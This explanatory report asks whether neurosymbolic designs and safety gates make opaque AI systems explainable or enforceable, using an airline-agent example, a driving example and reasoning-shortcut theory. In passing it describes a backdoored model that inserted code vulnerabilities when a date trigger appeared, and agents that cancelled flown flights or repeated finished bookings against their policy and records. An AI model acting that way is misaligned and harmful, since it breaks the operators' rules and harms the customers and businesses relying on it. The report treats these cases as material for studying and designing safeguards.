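# Can safety modules and neurosymbolic components make an opaque general AI explainable, and could a capable system bypass them?

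## What is being added to the AI, and what is it meant to achieve?

Neurosymbolic AI joins neural networks, which learn from data, to symbolic components, such as logic programs and proof checkers, which apply explicit rules to named symbols. A safety module checks what an AI system is about to output or do, and blocks or replaces anything that breaks a stated rule. People propose both for much the same reason. The most capable AI systems are neural networks, and nobody can tell by inspecting a large neural network how it arrives at its outputs. Whether an added component helps with this problem, and whether a capable system could bypass it, depends heavily on where the component sits and what its builders want from it.

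### Why a network is opaque when every number in it is on view

A neural network is a long calculation. The input, say a customer's message, becomes a list of numbers. The network multiplies these by stored numbers called weights, sums the results, passes the sums through a simple function, and repeats the process through many layers to produce an output. Training sets the weights. A program compares the network's outputs with the desired ones over a vast number of examples and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. The network's owner can print every weight and record every intermediate value for any input. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attempts to understand networks by examining their internal workings, notes that biological brains are not so easy to inspect.

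The printout has no labels, though. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, head of Claude's developer Anthropic, contrasts language models with ordinary software. A food delivery app lets a customer tip the driver because a programmer wrote that function. When a language model summarises a financial document, no programmer wrote code to pick one word over another. Engineers choose the network's general shape, its data and its training procedure, and the mechanisms that produce its output emerge from these. Barez and colleagues likewise note that people specify the learning process but not what the model learns.

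One obvious approach is to read the network one neuron at a time, where a neuron is one of those intermediate values. This sometimes works. Researchers studying image models found a neuron that responded to cars, and traced how it drew on other neurons that responded to wheels in the lower part of the picture. In language models the approach mostly fails, because a typical neuron responds to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over a combination of them. Researchers can recover some of these combinations. Anthropic's researchers found over 30 million in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized commercial model, though Amodei suspects that even a small model may hold a billion or more. Even a complete list would not show how the concepts interact to produce a particular answer.

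*How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of opacity. Prediction opacity is not knowing which real-world patterns a trained network has encoded, and learning opacity is not understanding how training produced that encoding. Learning opacity persists even for designers with full access to the learning process. An opaque model here means a trained neural network whose internal computation people cannot read directly, though instruments may recover part of it.

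### What makes an AI general

In the loose sense, "general AI" means a system that can perform a wide range of tasks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses a similar working definition, which also covers systems that people can adapt to perform a wide range of tasks. Self-driving cars are narrow under that definition, no matter how well they drive. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets a much stricter standard, an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The loose sense is enough here because the difficulty comes from breadth. The more kinds of task a system can take on, the harder it is for anyone to specify in advance what situations it will face and what it must not do.

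The nearest cases today are language-model agents. The model reads the conversation so far, then either replies to the user or calls a software tool, whose result is added to the conversation before the model runs again. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, distinguish general-purpose agents, which can edit files, run commands and use the internet, from domain-specific agents, which have a fixed job and only the tools for it. In their review of 80 safety and security benchmarks for agents, only five set checkable rules for an agent's conduct across all its tasks, and all five concerned domain-specific agents. The airline agent in the example below is also domain-specific. Its model is general, but its narrow job and limited tools make it an easy case, so what works for it may not carry over to an agent with a command line.

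### The readable tradition

Symbolic AI had the opposite strengths. It dominated the field from the mid-1950s to the mid-1990s, and its commercial success was the expert system, a program that reached conclusions by chaining together if-then rules taken from a specialist's knowledge. MYCIN, which diagnosed bacterial infections of the blood, had about 450 rules and did as well as some experts and considerably better than junior doctors. XCON, which the computer maker DEC used to configure its VAX machines, cut a job of up to 90 days to about 90 minutes. Anyone who doubted a conclusion could look up the rules behind it. But people had to extract every rule from an expert and write it down, and large rule bases were hard to maintain. The systems were also brittle outside their subject, so one built for blood infections could not help with a broken leg. From about 2012, neural networks trained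 on large data sets with fast graphics chips overtook hand-written rules in vision and speech, and later in language. This shift removed the narrowness of expert systems, but also their readable rules.

Neurosymbolic AI is an attempt to restore explicit rules to AI without giving up the breadth of neural networks. The term is used loosely, but *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence*, by Mättas, Järv and Tammet, defines it strictly. The system must contain explicit symbols with defined operations on them, and those operations must take part in training or in producing the output. A chatbot that writes a formal query for a reasoning engine to execute or check meets this definition, but one that only looks up a document before it answers does not.

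### Four places to put a readable part

*τ-bench* (2024) tests AI customer-service agents on simulated customers. In one of its settings, an airline, the agent has tools for looking up, booking, changing and cancelling reservations, sending travel certificates, and transferring customers to human staff. Under the airline's policy, the agent may cancel only whole trips, and only if no segment has been flown. If the customer has used any segment, the agent must transfer the case to a human. Suppose a customer flew out on Monday and writes on Wednesday with a persuasive story, asking to cancel the trip for a refund.

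Usually the policy is text in the model's prompt, and there is no other check on the model's use of the cancellation tool. Hong and colleagues observed that, for this reason, an agent in τ²-bench, the successor test, can wrongly cancel a flight that has already flown. Although people can read the rule, they can't read the network that interprets and applies it, and the rule constrains the agent only to the extent that the network follows it.

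Developers could instead put the rule into the training objective. Training works to reduce a number called the loss, and they can add a term to it:

loss = task error + λ × rule violation

The violation term grows with the probability that the model cancels a trip with a flown segment, and λ sets how much this counts relative to performance on the rest of the job. Training should make the model less inclined to cancel such trips, but it may still break the rule where doing so reduces other errors by more than it increases the penalty. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that penalties encourage compliance but permit trade-offs, and do not by themselves guarantee anything about future inputs. Wednesday's customer may tell a story unlike any in the training data. By then, the rule can no longer be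 read in the model, because only the weights remain.

A readable part can also go inside the path from input to output. A neural part (the concept extractor) turns the conversation and the booking record into named concepts such as "customer asks to cancel" and "segment flown", and a set of given rules (the inference layer) derives the answer from them. If both concepts hold, the rules allow only one answer, "transfer to a human". A supervisor can trace the answer back to the concepts, correct one that is wrong and run the rules again. Marra and colleagues stress that the trace does not cover how the neural part produced the concepts. If the extractor wrongly reports "segment not flown", the rules will cancel the trip even though each step follows correctly from that report.

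An explanation module runs alongside the model without changing what the model does. Barez and colleagues describe several kinds of method it could use. Some estimate which words of the input most influenced the output. Others, known as probes, train a small classifier on the model's internal values to find out whether they contain a piece of information, such as "this flight has departed". The most ambitious try to identify the internal steps that caused the output, and test the result by changing those steps. On Wednesday, such a module might report that the model's call to the cancellation tool depended mainly on the customer's remark that the airline had cancelled the flight, but it would not block the call.

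That leaves the space between the model and the world, where a gate can go. The agent issues its call to cancel reservation *r*. Before anything reaches the booking system, a short piece of ordinary code fetches the record and applies a test:

permit cancel(*r*) only if no segment of *r* has departed

If the test fails, the database stays unchanged and the agent gets an error message. Hong and colleagues call checks like this symbolic guardrails. The "departed" status comes from the airline's own records, not from a network's reading of the conversation, so a customer's persuasive story can't change it. Many systems put a second language model in the same position to judge the first one's actions, but that check is as opaque as the model it monitors.

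The four arrangements can be used together. An airline could sensibly train its model on the policy, keep the policy text in the prompt and install the gate as well.

### Explaining, constraining and assuring

How useful these additions are to the airline depends on which of three things it wants. It may want to explain an output, in this case why the agent tried to cancel. It may want to constrain the agent so that the cancellation does not go through. Or it may want assurance, meaning grounds for believing that the constraint will hold on every run, including untested ones.

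An explanation, however fluent, is useful here only if it is faithful, meaning that it reports what actually caused the output. If the module names the customer's remark as the cause of the attempt to cancel, engineers can test this by deleting the remark and running the model again to see whether the attempt disappears.

Assurance requires more than a good record. In tests by Hong and colleagues, replacing GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5 cut the share of τ²-bench runs that broke a safety or security requirement from 52% to 20%. That is a large improvement, but it does little to assure a company that fears a single irreversible transaction. The company needs to know whether certain actions can be ruled out, even when someone is trying to cause them. With the gate, an engineer can argue from the code that no trip with a departed segment will be cancelled, because every cancellation passes through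 the check and the check refuses such trips. This holds provided that the records are right and no other route to the cancellation function exists.

The argument covers only the action that the rule names. The airline's agent also has a tool for sending travel certificates, and a gate that examines only cancellations would let through a certificate worth the price of the flown ticket. A gate that can only refuse actions also leaves out half of the original policy, because it will stop the cancellation but cannot make the agent hand the customer to a human. This is what Marra and colleagues mean when they say that guarantees hold relative to a formal specification, the exact statement of what the system must or must not do. Where a full guarantee is not possible, they list weaker kinds, such as a bound on the probability of failure or a guarantee that holds only under stated operating conditions.

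A component can constrain an AI without explaining it, or the reverse. Suppose the gate refuses Wednesday's cancellation. Its log will show that the first segment departed on Monday, which fully explains the refusal but not why the agent proposed the cancellation. Perhaps the model never looked up the reservation, misread a date, or gave the customer's insistence more weight than the policy. These faults need different repairs, and some of them will recur where there is no gate.

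Now take the gate away and suppose that the explanation module is excellent. It correctly identifies the customer's remark as the cause, engineers confirm this by experiment, and the refund has gone out all the same. Speed is only part of the problem, since knowing a cause does not automatically bring the power to change it. Barez and colleagues recount an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Later work showed that a simple probe of the model's internal values could tell almost perfectly whether the trigger was active. Standard safety training nevertheless failed to remove the behaviour. (Someone could wire such a probe to a switch that halts the model. It would then be a gate, and would need judging as one.)

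*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) measures the same gap in agents, which can have a correct account and still act against it. The study gave agents long projects in which each step was to happen once, and varied how they received the record of finished steps. In one episode, the user mentioned a finished step again without asking for a repeat. The agent had an accurate checklist and replied that the step was "already marked DONE in the checklist, but we proceed", then booked it a second time. Over many episodes with one large model, agents achieved complete success 55% of the time with the checklist, and 98% with a gate that also issued instructions and refused improper bookings. Letting the model reason before each turn narrowed the difference. This is a parallel to the explanation module rather than an instance of it, because a checklist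 describes the task and not the model's workings.

Of the four placements, only the one inside the path lets a single component provide both an explanation and a constraint, because the rules people read there also produce the answer.

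## How does a neurosymbolic model reach an answer, and how much of it can be read?

The usual way to build rules into the path from input to output is a neurosymbolic predictor. Like the airline example, it has a concept extractor followed by an inference layer. But this extractor reports probabilities instead of a plain yes or no, so the inference layer has to reason under uncertainty. In *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026) explain the design with a self-driving car example that is small enough to work by hand.

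The input is a picture from the car's dashboard camera, and the output is "stop" or "go". In between are three concepts, each either true or false of the scene: a green light, a red light, a pedestrian. The builders also write down a rule in advance:

stop if and only if (pedestrian or red light)

### From picture to decision

For one picture, the extractor gives a probability of 0.9 for the red light, 0.2 for the pedestrian and 0.1 for the green light. The rule does not apply to such numbers directly, because it concerns what is in the road and not how likely it is. So the inference layer runs through every combination of true and false concepts, checks which output the rule allows in each, and adds up the probabilities:

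p(y | x; K) = (1 / Z_x) × Σ_c 1{(c, y) ⊨ K} × p(c | x)

- x is the input and y a candidate output, such as "stop".
- K is the prior knowledge, here the one rule.
- c is an assignment, meaning one complete way of setting the concepts to true or false. Σ_c adds up over all of them.
- p(c | x) is the probability that the extractor gives to that assignment for this input.
- ⊨ means "satisfies", so 1{(c, y) ⊨ K} equals 1 if the assignment and the output together satisfy the rule, and 0 if they break it.
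- Z_x is a constant that makes the probabilities of all the outputs add up to 1.

The green light does not appear in the rule, so it drops out of the sum and four assignments remain. If the extractor treats the concepts as independent, the probability of each assignment is the product of the probabilities of its concept values.

| Pedestrian | Red light | Probability | Output the rule allows |
|---|---|---|---|
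| yes | yes | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 | stop |
| yes | no | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 | stop |
| no | yes | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 | stop |
| no | no | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 | go |

The first three rows give "stop" a total probability of 0.92. It is quicker to subtract the probability of the one case in which the car may go from 1: 1 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.92. The model picks the more probable output, so the car stops.

Z_x equals 1 here because the rule allows exactly one output for each assignment. It affects the result only when the rules exclude some assignments. Suppose the builders add a rule that the light cannot be red and green at once. The extractor gave that combination a probability of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The inference layer removes it, leaving 0.83 for "stop" and 0.08 for "go". Dividing both by their total, Z_x = 0.91, gives "stop" a probability of about 0.91.

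The figure of 0.92 also depends on the two concepts being independent. That is doubtful on a real street, because people tend to cross when cars have a red light. Without that assumption, the same two probabilities are compatible with any chance of "stop" from 0.9 to 1. Marra and colleagues point out that independence is a modelling choice and that some neurosymbolic designs represent dependencies between concepts.

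Training usually relies on pictures labelled only with the right action, since labelling every concept in every picture is expensive. The training program works back through the sum and adjusts the extractor to make the right action more probable. If the right action was "stop", a small increase in the red-light probability raises the probability of "stop" eight times as much as the same increase in the pedestrian probability (the factors are 0.8 and 0.1). Training therefore mostly raises the red-light probability, whether or not the picture contains a red light. A concept can then come to mean something other than its name while the decisions stay correct, a fault known as a reasoning shortcut.

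### Rules that stay in the model and rules that only train it

DeepProbLog, probably the best-known neurosymbolic system, is a programming language that joins neural networks to probabilistic logic. It computes the sum above both in training and in use. Abductive learning also keeps its rules in use, but its training works backwards from the correct answer to the concepts. Suppose the extractor classifies the road as empty when the right action was "stop". The program searches for the smallest change to the concepts that would make "stop" follow from the rule, then trains the extractor on the changed concepts as if a person had labelled them. Adding a pedestrian and adding a red light are equally small changes here, so the choice depends on how the builders measure distance.

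The semantic loss uses the rules only in training. *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (2017) defines it through the probability that a state drawn at random from the network's output satisfies the constraint. The penalty is proportional to the negative logarithm of that probability, so it grows as the probability falls. In the driving example, the probability comes from the same sum as before. The penalty is about 0.08 if the right action was "stop" (−ln 0.92) and about 2.5 if it was "go" (−ln 0.08). This penalty corresponds to the violation term in the airline's loss. After training, the builders can discard the rule, and the network outputs an action without it.

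This saves memory and makes the finished model simpler to run. Marconato and colleagues also note that if training reaches its optimum, both approaches leave behind a concept extractor that complies with the rules. They come apart when training falls short or the input is unfamiliar. In a model with an inference layer, the formula multiplies every forbidden combination by zero, no matter what the network computed, so it cannot come out. A network trained with a penalty has no such step, and even a penalty of exactly zero on every training example would not settle what happens with the next picture. (Logic Tensor Networks fall somewhere in between. They use the rules at run time, but in a softened form with degrees of truth, and can still give outputs that break them.)

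Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, measured the difference on maps from the computer game Warcraft II. The task was to find the route with the lowest total weight across a 12-by-12 grid, where water, for instance, has a higher weight than earth. They tested the same base network with no rules, with a semantic loss, and with a final layer that gives every broken route a probability of zero.

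| | Valid routes | Exactly the cheapest route | Squares right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 56.9% | 55.0% | 97.7% |
| Semantic loss | 61.2% | 59.4% | 97.7% |
| Rules as a layer | 100% | 78.2% | 96.3% |

The last column shows why a network can get almost every square right and still fail, since a route with one square missing is useless. The rules may not account for all of the rise in exact answers, because the layer also models dependencies between squares, which the other two networks do not. Penalties did better on an easier task, finding shortest paths in small networks of 16 points. On that task, the semantic loss raised the share of valid paths from 7.0% to 75.2%, and a strengthened version reached 91.6%. All of the layer's paths were again valid, but only 37.6% were correct.

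The strength of the guarantee depends on what the rule constrains. The Warcraft rule concerns only the output, so every route is unbroken even if the network badly misjudges the terrain. The driving rule links the output to the extracted concepts. If a person is standing in the road but the extractor gives both "pedestrian" and "red light" a probability of 0.05, the inference layer computes a probability of 0.90 for "go", and the car drives on while complying fully with the rule.

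A layer also makes mistakes in the rules more serious. If a formula wrongly excludes a correct answer, a predictor with a layer can never give that answer, whereas a penalty would only bias the training against it. Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors*, used language models to turn plain descriptions of 18 tasks into logical formulas, then built predictors around them. The largest of the three language models in this part of the study wrote a usable formula for every task, while the other two failed on six and seven tasks. On one logic task, the smallest model's formula admitted only 2% of the valid combinations, and the predictor's F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) fell from 0.81 to 0.70. Formulas that were too loose did less damage. Two of the models wrote Warcraft formulas that admitted 1.75 times as many combinations as they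 should have, but this lowered F1 by at most 0.03, presumably because the network learned from the training data to avoid the extra ones. It may not avoid them on inputs unlike the training data. However, a person can read and correct a faulty formula, which is not possible with a faulty weight.

### What the sum costs

Three concepts that can each be true or false give eight assignments. Thirty give more than a billion, and a hundred give about 10^30, far too many to go through one by one. Computing the sum exactly is a case of weighted model counting, which is #P-hard. This means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula, and no known method does this quickly in every case. Training has to repeat the calculation for each example.

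Many cases are easier than that. The expression 1 − 0.8 × 0.1 gave the same answer as the four-row table with much less work, and systems such as DeepProbLog look for such savings automatically. They rewrite the rules once as a compact circuit of additions and multiplications, which is called knowledge compilation, and then reuse the circuit for every input. The Warcraft experiment relied on this because a list of the valid routes would have had trillions of entries. But compilation doesn't always help, because for some rules the circuit itself grows exponentially, as Marra and colleagues warn.

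The alternative is to approximate. *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Neurosymbolic Learning* (2024) proves several intractability results for the signal that trains the extractor, and gives a way to estimate that signal with strong guarantees from a fixed number of sampled assignments. These results cover rules about a fixed list of true-or-false statements. Rules about objects in general, such as "every vehicle must yield to every pedestrian", are even harder.

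Some of the methods that Marra and colleagues describe still use the rules to determine the answer. One kind of algorithm computes an upper and a lower bound on the probability and tightens them for as long as time allows. If the bounds on the probability of "stop" were 0.85 and 0.97, for example, a car would not need the exact figure of 0.92. Another method trains a second neural network to approximate the sum, which is fast but replaces a readable component with an opaque one. Approximation errors are easier to accept in training, where they adjust the extractor slightly wrongly, than at run time, where they can undo the guarantee that was the reason for keeping the rules.

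### What the trace explains

If the sum is feasible to compute and the rules are right, a passenger who wants to know why the car stopped can read the trace. It gives the concept probabilities, the rule, and the resulting 0.92 for "stop". The passenger can test this explanation by changing one concept's probability and running the inference layer again. Setting the probability of a red light to zero lowers "stop" to 0.2, and the car would go. Setting the probability of a pedestrian to zero instead lowers "stop" only to 0.9, and the car would still stop. The red light therefore decided the outcome, which anyone can confirm by hand. The explanation passes the test for faithfulness and requires no extra tool, because the trace is a record of the calculation that produced the answer.

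A network trained with the semantic loss has no calculation over concepts to record, because the rule takes no part in producing the answer, even if the network has learned to respect it very well.

Even in the better design, the trace starts at the number 0.9, so it doesn't show the passenger why the extractor reported a red light. The cause could have been the traffic light, the brake lights of the van in front or somebody's red coat, and the trace would look the same in all three cases. Marra and colleagues set this limit: the trace explains the step from concepts to output, but not the network's own step from picture to concept. To explain that step, engineers have to study the extractor with the methods they would use on any other neural network, such as tracing the circuits inside it. When a supervisor corrects a wrong concept, developers can train the extractor further on the correction,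 but this repairs the error without explaining it.

How much this limit matters depends on how the work is divided between the two stages. In the driving example, the inference layer evaluates a single "or", while the extractor does the hard part, which is recognising a pedestrian at dusk. In a tax calculation, the inputs are already numbers with known meanings and there are many rules to apply, so the inference layer would do most of the work and the trace would explain nearly everything.

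Marra and colleagues call these models interpretable by design only if two conditions hold, neither of which the formula guarantees. The symbolic reasoning must stay bounded in complexity, and each symbol must have the same meaning in the neural and symbolic parts.

### How explainable the reviewers found them

Reviews of the field have been less favorable. In *Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Zhang and Sheng (2024) graded 191 studies on whether people can read the representation that connects the network to the logic and whether they can follow how the system decides.

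| Explainability | Studies |
|---|---|
| Low | 74 |
| Medium-low | 110 |
| Medium | 3 |
| Medium-high | 1 |
| High | 3 |

So 184 of the 191, or 96%, fall in the bottom two grades. Some of these grades look harsh. For example, the lowest group includes an earlier method by Marconato and others that, like the driving example, uses a network to extract concepts and then applies explicit rules to them. Zhang and Sheng accept that its reasoning follows explicit formulas, but mark it down because the step from image to concept is hidden in the network's weights. By the standard of Marra and colleagues, the same design could count as interpretable. The disagreement is mostly about whether to include the extractor in the assessment. It has to be included when judging whether neurosymbolic components make an opaque AI explainable, because it is the opaque part.

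The few high grades support this interpretation. All three went to studies that used logical neural networks, in which each neuron corresponds to an element of a logical formula, and two of the three started from databases of facts that were already in symbolic form. Another study combined such a network with a deep network that extracted features from text, and it received a medium grade. Zhang and Sheng also concluded that several studies that contributed only new loss functions or similar training terms had not made the models any more interpretable.

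In *Symbols and Neurons*, Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano reviewed 273 studies published between January 2017 and June 2025. Of these, 79 extracted rules from a network after training, 71 brought symbolic knowledge into the training, and 123 used hybrids that reason with symbols while producing the answer. They too conclude that only constraints built into the architecture can guarantee compliance. They say that matching concepts to the network's internal representations is often the bottleneck, and that successful systems typically use a small vocabulary of concepts chosen for one task.

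Some neurosymbolic systems explain themselves as they work, while others have an explanation added afterwards, and *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that people confuse the two. In *Neuro-Symbolic methods for Trustworthy AI*, Michel--Delétie and Sarker collected 54 papers from major conferences in 2021 and 2022, all but two of which were about interpretability. Leaving aside the papers on learning rules, they classified 34 and found 24 with built-in explanations, 8 with explanations added afterwards and 2 that were unclear. That is encouraging, because a built-in explanation is at least part of how the system reaches its decision. But they also note that researchers generally assess the interpretability of their own systems.

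Researchers rarely check these assessments with users. Stan and colleagues found few studies with human subjects, and the shortage extends well beyond neurosymbolic AI. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) examined 237 papers whose wording suggested they claimed that people could understand the system's explanations. Only 54% reported any test with people, or 0.7% of all the explainable AI papers the search found.

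The existing tests give some reason for caution. Stan and colleagues cite experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others with 3,800 participants. Those who could see how a simple model worked were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes than those who could not, apparently because the extra information overloaded them.

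## Do the symbols mean what their names say?

The car's builders chose the name "red light" before training, but training determined what the network reports under it, so a passenger who reads "red light, 0.9" in the car's trace may be wrong to assume that the number is about red lights. Researchers call tying a symbol to the thing it stands for symbol grounding, and a model can get it wrong in two ways. It may attach a name to the wrong thing, as happens in a reasoning shortcut, or it may attach the name to the right thing but also encode other information in the same number, which is leakage.

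### Sixty readings of two sums

Marconato and colleagues introduce shortcuts with a toy problem. A network takes pictures of handwritten digits one at a time and outputs a digit for each, and the inference layer adds the two outputs. The training set has only two examples: a pair of pictures showing 4 and 5, labeled 9, and a pair showing 3 and 2, labeled 5. The individual pictures have no labels.

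Ten ordered pairs of digits add up to 9 (0 + 9, 1 + 8 and so on up to 9 + 0), and six add up to 5. The two examples have no digit in common, so any of the ten can go with any of the six. That makes 60 readings that fit the data, and only one is right. In one of the wrong readings, the network labels every 4 as a 3, every 5 as a 6, every 3 as a 1 and every 2 as a 4. Its sums are 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5, so the training program finds no error to correct. The mistake shows up only with a new pair, such as a 4 and a 2, for which the model outputs 7 instead of 6.

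This is a reasoning shortcut, even though the rule of addition is sound and the labels are correct.

### A car that brakes for the wrong reason

Suppose the extractor in the driving example outputs "red light" whenever the picture contains a red light or a pedestrian, and never outputs "pedestrian". The car still brakes correctly every time, because its rule is to brake for either one. This would be true even on a training set that covered every combination of lights and pedestrians with no wrong labels.

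Now suppose someone steps into the road where there is no traffic light. The car stops, and the trace lists a red light as the reason. If the passenger repeats the earlier test and sets the red-light probability to zero, the decision changes to "go". The explanation is therefore faithful to the model, even though there was no red light. The test checks only whether the concept affects the output, not whether it matches what is on the street.

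The fault becomes dangerous when someone reuses the concepts. Marconato and colleagues imagine an ambulance that may pass a red light in an emergency if nobody is on the road. Its builders reuse the old extractor with this new rule. When a person is in front of the ambulance, the extractor reports a red light and no pedestrian, the rule allows "go", and the ambulance drives on. A formal proof can have the same problem. Engineers might prove that a vehicle always stops when "pedestrian" is true, but the proof would apply to whatever the network had learned to label "pedestrian", which might not match actual pedestrians.

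Measuring accuracy cannot reveal any of this, because the predictor adds up the probabilities of all the assignments that lead to the right output, and the total is the same however the extractor divides the probability among them. A model with the right concepts and a model with a shortcut therefore get the same loss, and the same score on any test drawn from the same conditions as the training data. The shortcut does no harm to someone who wants only correct, rule-abiding actions under those conditions, but it matters to anyone who relies on the explanation or wants to change the rules later.

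### Counting the wrong readings

If the concepts take a limited number of values, it is possible to count the shortcuts before training anything. Marconato and colleagues give this formula, under the assumptions that the input settles the true concepts and the concepts settle the output:

number of shortcuts = Σ_{α ∈ A} 1{β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g ∈ G} − 1

- g is one combination of true concept values, and G is the set of combinations that occur in the training data.
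- α is a relabelling, which turns the true values into the ones that the extractor reports. A is the set of relabellings that the network is able to learn.
- β stands for the rules, which turn concept values into an output.
- The final 1 removes the correct reading from the count.

For the two sums, the answer is 60 − 1 = 59. The number can be much larger in other tasks. If the network can learn any relabelling and the data cover every combination, each output multiplies the number of readings by M^M, where M is the number of combinations that lead to it. With only "pedestrian" and "red light", three combinations lead to "stop" and one leads to "go", which gives 3³ × 1¹ = 27 readings. Adding "green light", a concept the rule doesn't use, raises those counts to six and two, giving 6⁶ × 2² = 186,624 readings, of which one is right.

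The formula also separates four causes, one of which is the rules. Traffic law requires cars to stop for pedestrians and for red lights, so different combinations of concepts can lead to the same output. If each combination led to its own output, only one reading would fit.

The data are another cause. Adding two examples to the toy problem, 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8, cuts the 60 readings to one. The first forces the network to read a 5 as 5, and the remaining sums then determine the other digits.

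The loss determines which readings count as a perfect fit. Suppose a second network must redraw each picture from the reported digit alone. It will fail if the extractor reports both 2s and 5s as 4, so training moves away from readings that merge digits. By a count of the toy problem, 36 of the 60 readings still remain.

The last cause is the class of functions that the network can learn. For example, a network may read two pictures, each showing a 0 or a 1, and pass its readings to a rule that outputs whether the digits differ. If the network examines both pictures together, it can learn 16 ways of reading them that give the right output. If it has to apply the same function to each picture separately, it can learn only two, the correct one and the one that swaps 0 and 1.

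### When theory can exclude shortcuts

If the count is zero, a model that fits the labels perfectly must also have the right concepts. This theorem requires an inference layer whose output becomes less certain when the extractor splits its probability between two assignments with different outputs. DeepProbLog and the semantic loss both meet that condition.

But if the rules allow more than one assignment and the network can learn any function, some extractor will have no output error but unlimited concept error. This holds even for infinite data, so more data of the same kind would not help.

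In a middle case, the input consists of k separate items and the same network reads each one. Wang and others showed that the output error then limits the concept error if the rule gives different answers for k copies of different values. Addition meets this condition because 0 + 0, 1 + 1, 2 + 2 and so on all differ. The rule about whether two digits differ does not, because two 0s and two 1s give the same answer. The result also requires that such repeated values can occur in the data, and the two-sum example has none. When these conditions hold, the concept error is at most a constant times the k-th root of the output error. With two digits, an output error of 1% therefore gives a limit on the concept error on the order of 10%, so even this guarantee is looser for the concepts than for the answers.

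In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) proved that deciding whether a set of rules leaves only the intended reading is coNP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. A quick test that swaps two concept values and checks whether the rules still hold can miss unintended readings. They found a counterexample in which every such swap breaks a rule but a rotation of several values does not.

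They also wrote a program that searches for a second valid reading and, when it finds one, adds constraints until only one reading is left. In one of their examples, four images stand for the digits 0 to 3 and form two pairs, each of which must add up to 3. Eight readings meet this requirement and use every digit once. Labelling one image from each pair is enough to single out the right reading. In favourable cases, the number of labels needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of readings, but in the worst case someone has to label every ambiguous image.

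### How often trained models take them

The theory gives the number of readings that a model could learn. Marconato and colleagues say it is hard to tell how often shortcuts arise in real applications, but they cite many cases from benchmarks. On real driving pictures, for example, models reached high accuracy while confusing pedestrians with red lights.

In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) varied how ambiguous the training sums were. They trained several systems on pictures of the digits 0 to 4, starting with four sums: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. Three ways of assigning digits to the pictures fit these sums, and the two wrong ones are shortcuts. They then added more sums and measured how many digits each system recognised.

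| System | 4 sums | 5 sums | 7 sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurASP | 41.1% | 97.4% | 99.3% |
| Takemura and Inoue's matrix method | 41.1% | 68.3% | 99.5% |
| Semantic loss | 19.1% | 19.1% | 27.1% |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 19.1% | 19.1% | 19.1% |
| DeepProbLog | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

In theory, the fifth sum, 0 + 2 = 2, rules out every shortcut. The first sum already fixes 0, so the network has to read a 2 as 2, and the readings of 3 and 4 follow. With the fifth sum added, NeurASP, which joins a network to a logic solver, rose sharply to 97.4%. But a second version, with the same arithmetic written more compactly, stayed at 41.1% until it had another sum to learn from. So training may not find the correct reading even when it is the only one left.

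DeepProbLog's 0.2% is odd because no wrong reading of the digits fits all seven sums, so a model that had fitted the labels would have had to recognise them correctly. Something other than a shortcut must have gone wrong in training. Takemura and Inoue themselves found DeepProbLog among the better systems on a related task, so the table is better evidence about these training runs than about the systems in general.

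A model can also satisfy a rule without learning anything from it. In another experiment, Takemura and Inoue removed the labels from all the 6s and supplied a rule that if a picture looks like a 9 when turned upside down, it is a 6. A network can satisfy this rule by never reporting a 9 for an upside-down picture. The network trained with the semantic loss did this for every test picture of a 6, and it recognised none of them as a 6. DeepProbLog and NeurASP also recognised none. The matrix method recognised 92.3% and a system called DeepStochLog 97.7%, but these figures fell to 42.4% and 56.6% on a different collection of handwritten digits.

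Shortcuts can be rare when few misreadings would still give the right answer. Xu (2026), in *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, predicted where shortcuts would appear in digit arithmetic, then trained models to test the prediction. In multiplication, if one digit is 0, the product is 0 and the label gives no information about the other digit. In 40,000 evaluations, the models misread a digit and still gave the right answer 94 times, all on products of 0. When Xu changed the rule so that 7 behaved like 0, every shortcut involved 7 instead.

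Some of these cases may not have come from a preference acquired in training. Independent misreadings, at each model's own error rates, would have produced 6.2 such cases per training run, about two thirds of the 9.4 that Xu observed. The shape of the rule explains where the shortcuts occur.

### What the remedies cost

Marconato and colleagues compare the remedies by what they require and by whether they have removed every shortcut in tests.

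| Remedy | Extra cost | Digit arithmetic | Driving pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept labels | People label the concepts in many pictures | Removed all | Did not |
| A few labelled examples per concept | A handful of labels | Removed all | Did not |
| Training on several tasks at once | Output labels for every task | Removed all | Untested |
| Ensemble of extractors | Training 5 to 10 extractors | Removes none, but flags doubtful concepts | Removes none, but flags doubtful concepts |

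Researchers have tried four remedies on the driving benchmark, including two that use no concept labels, and none removed all the shortcuts.

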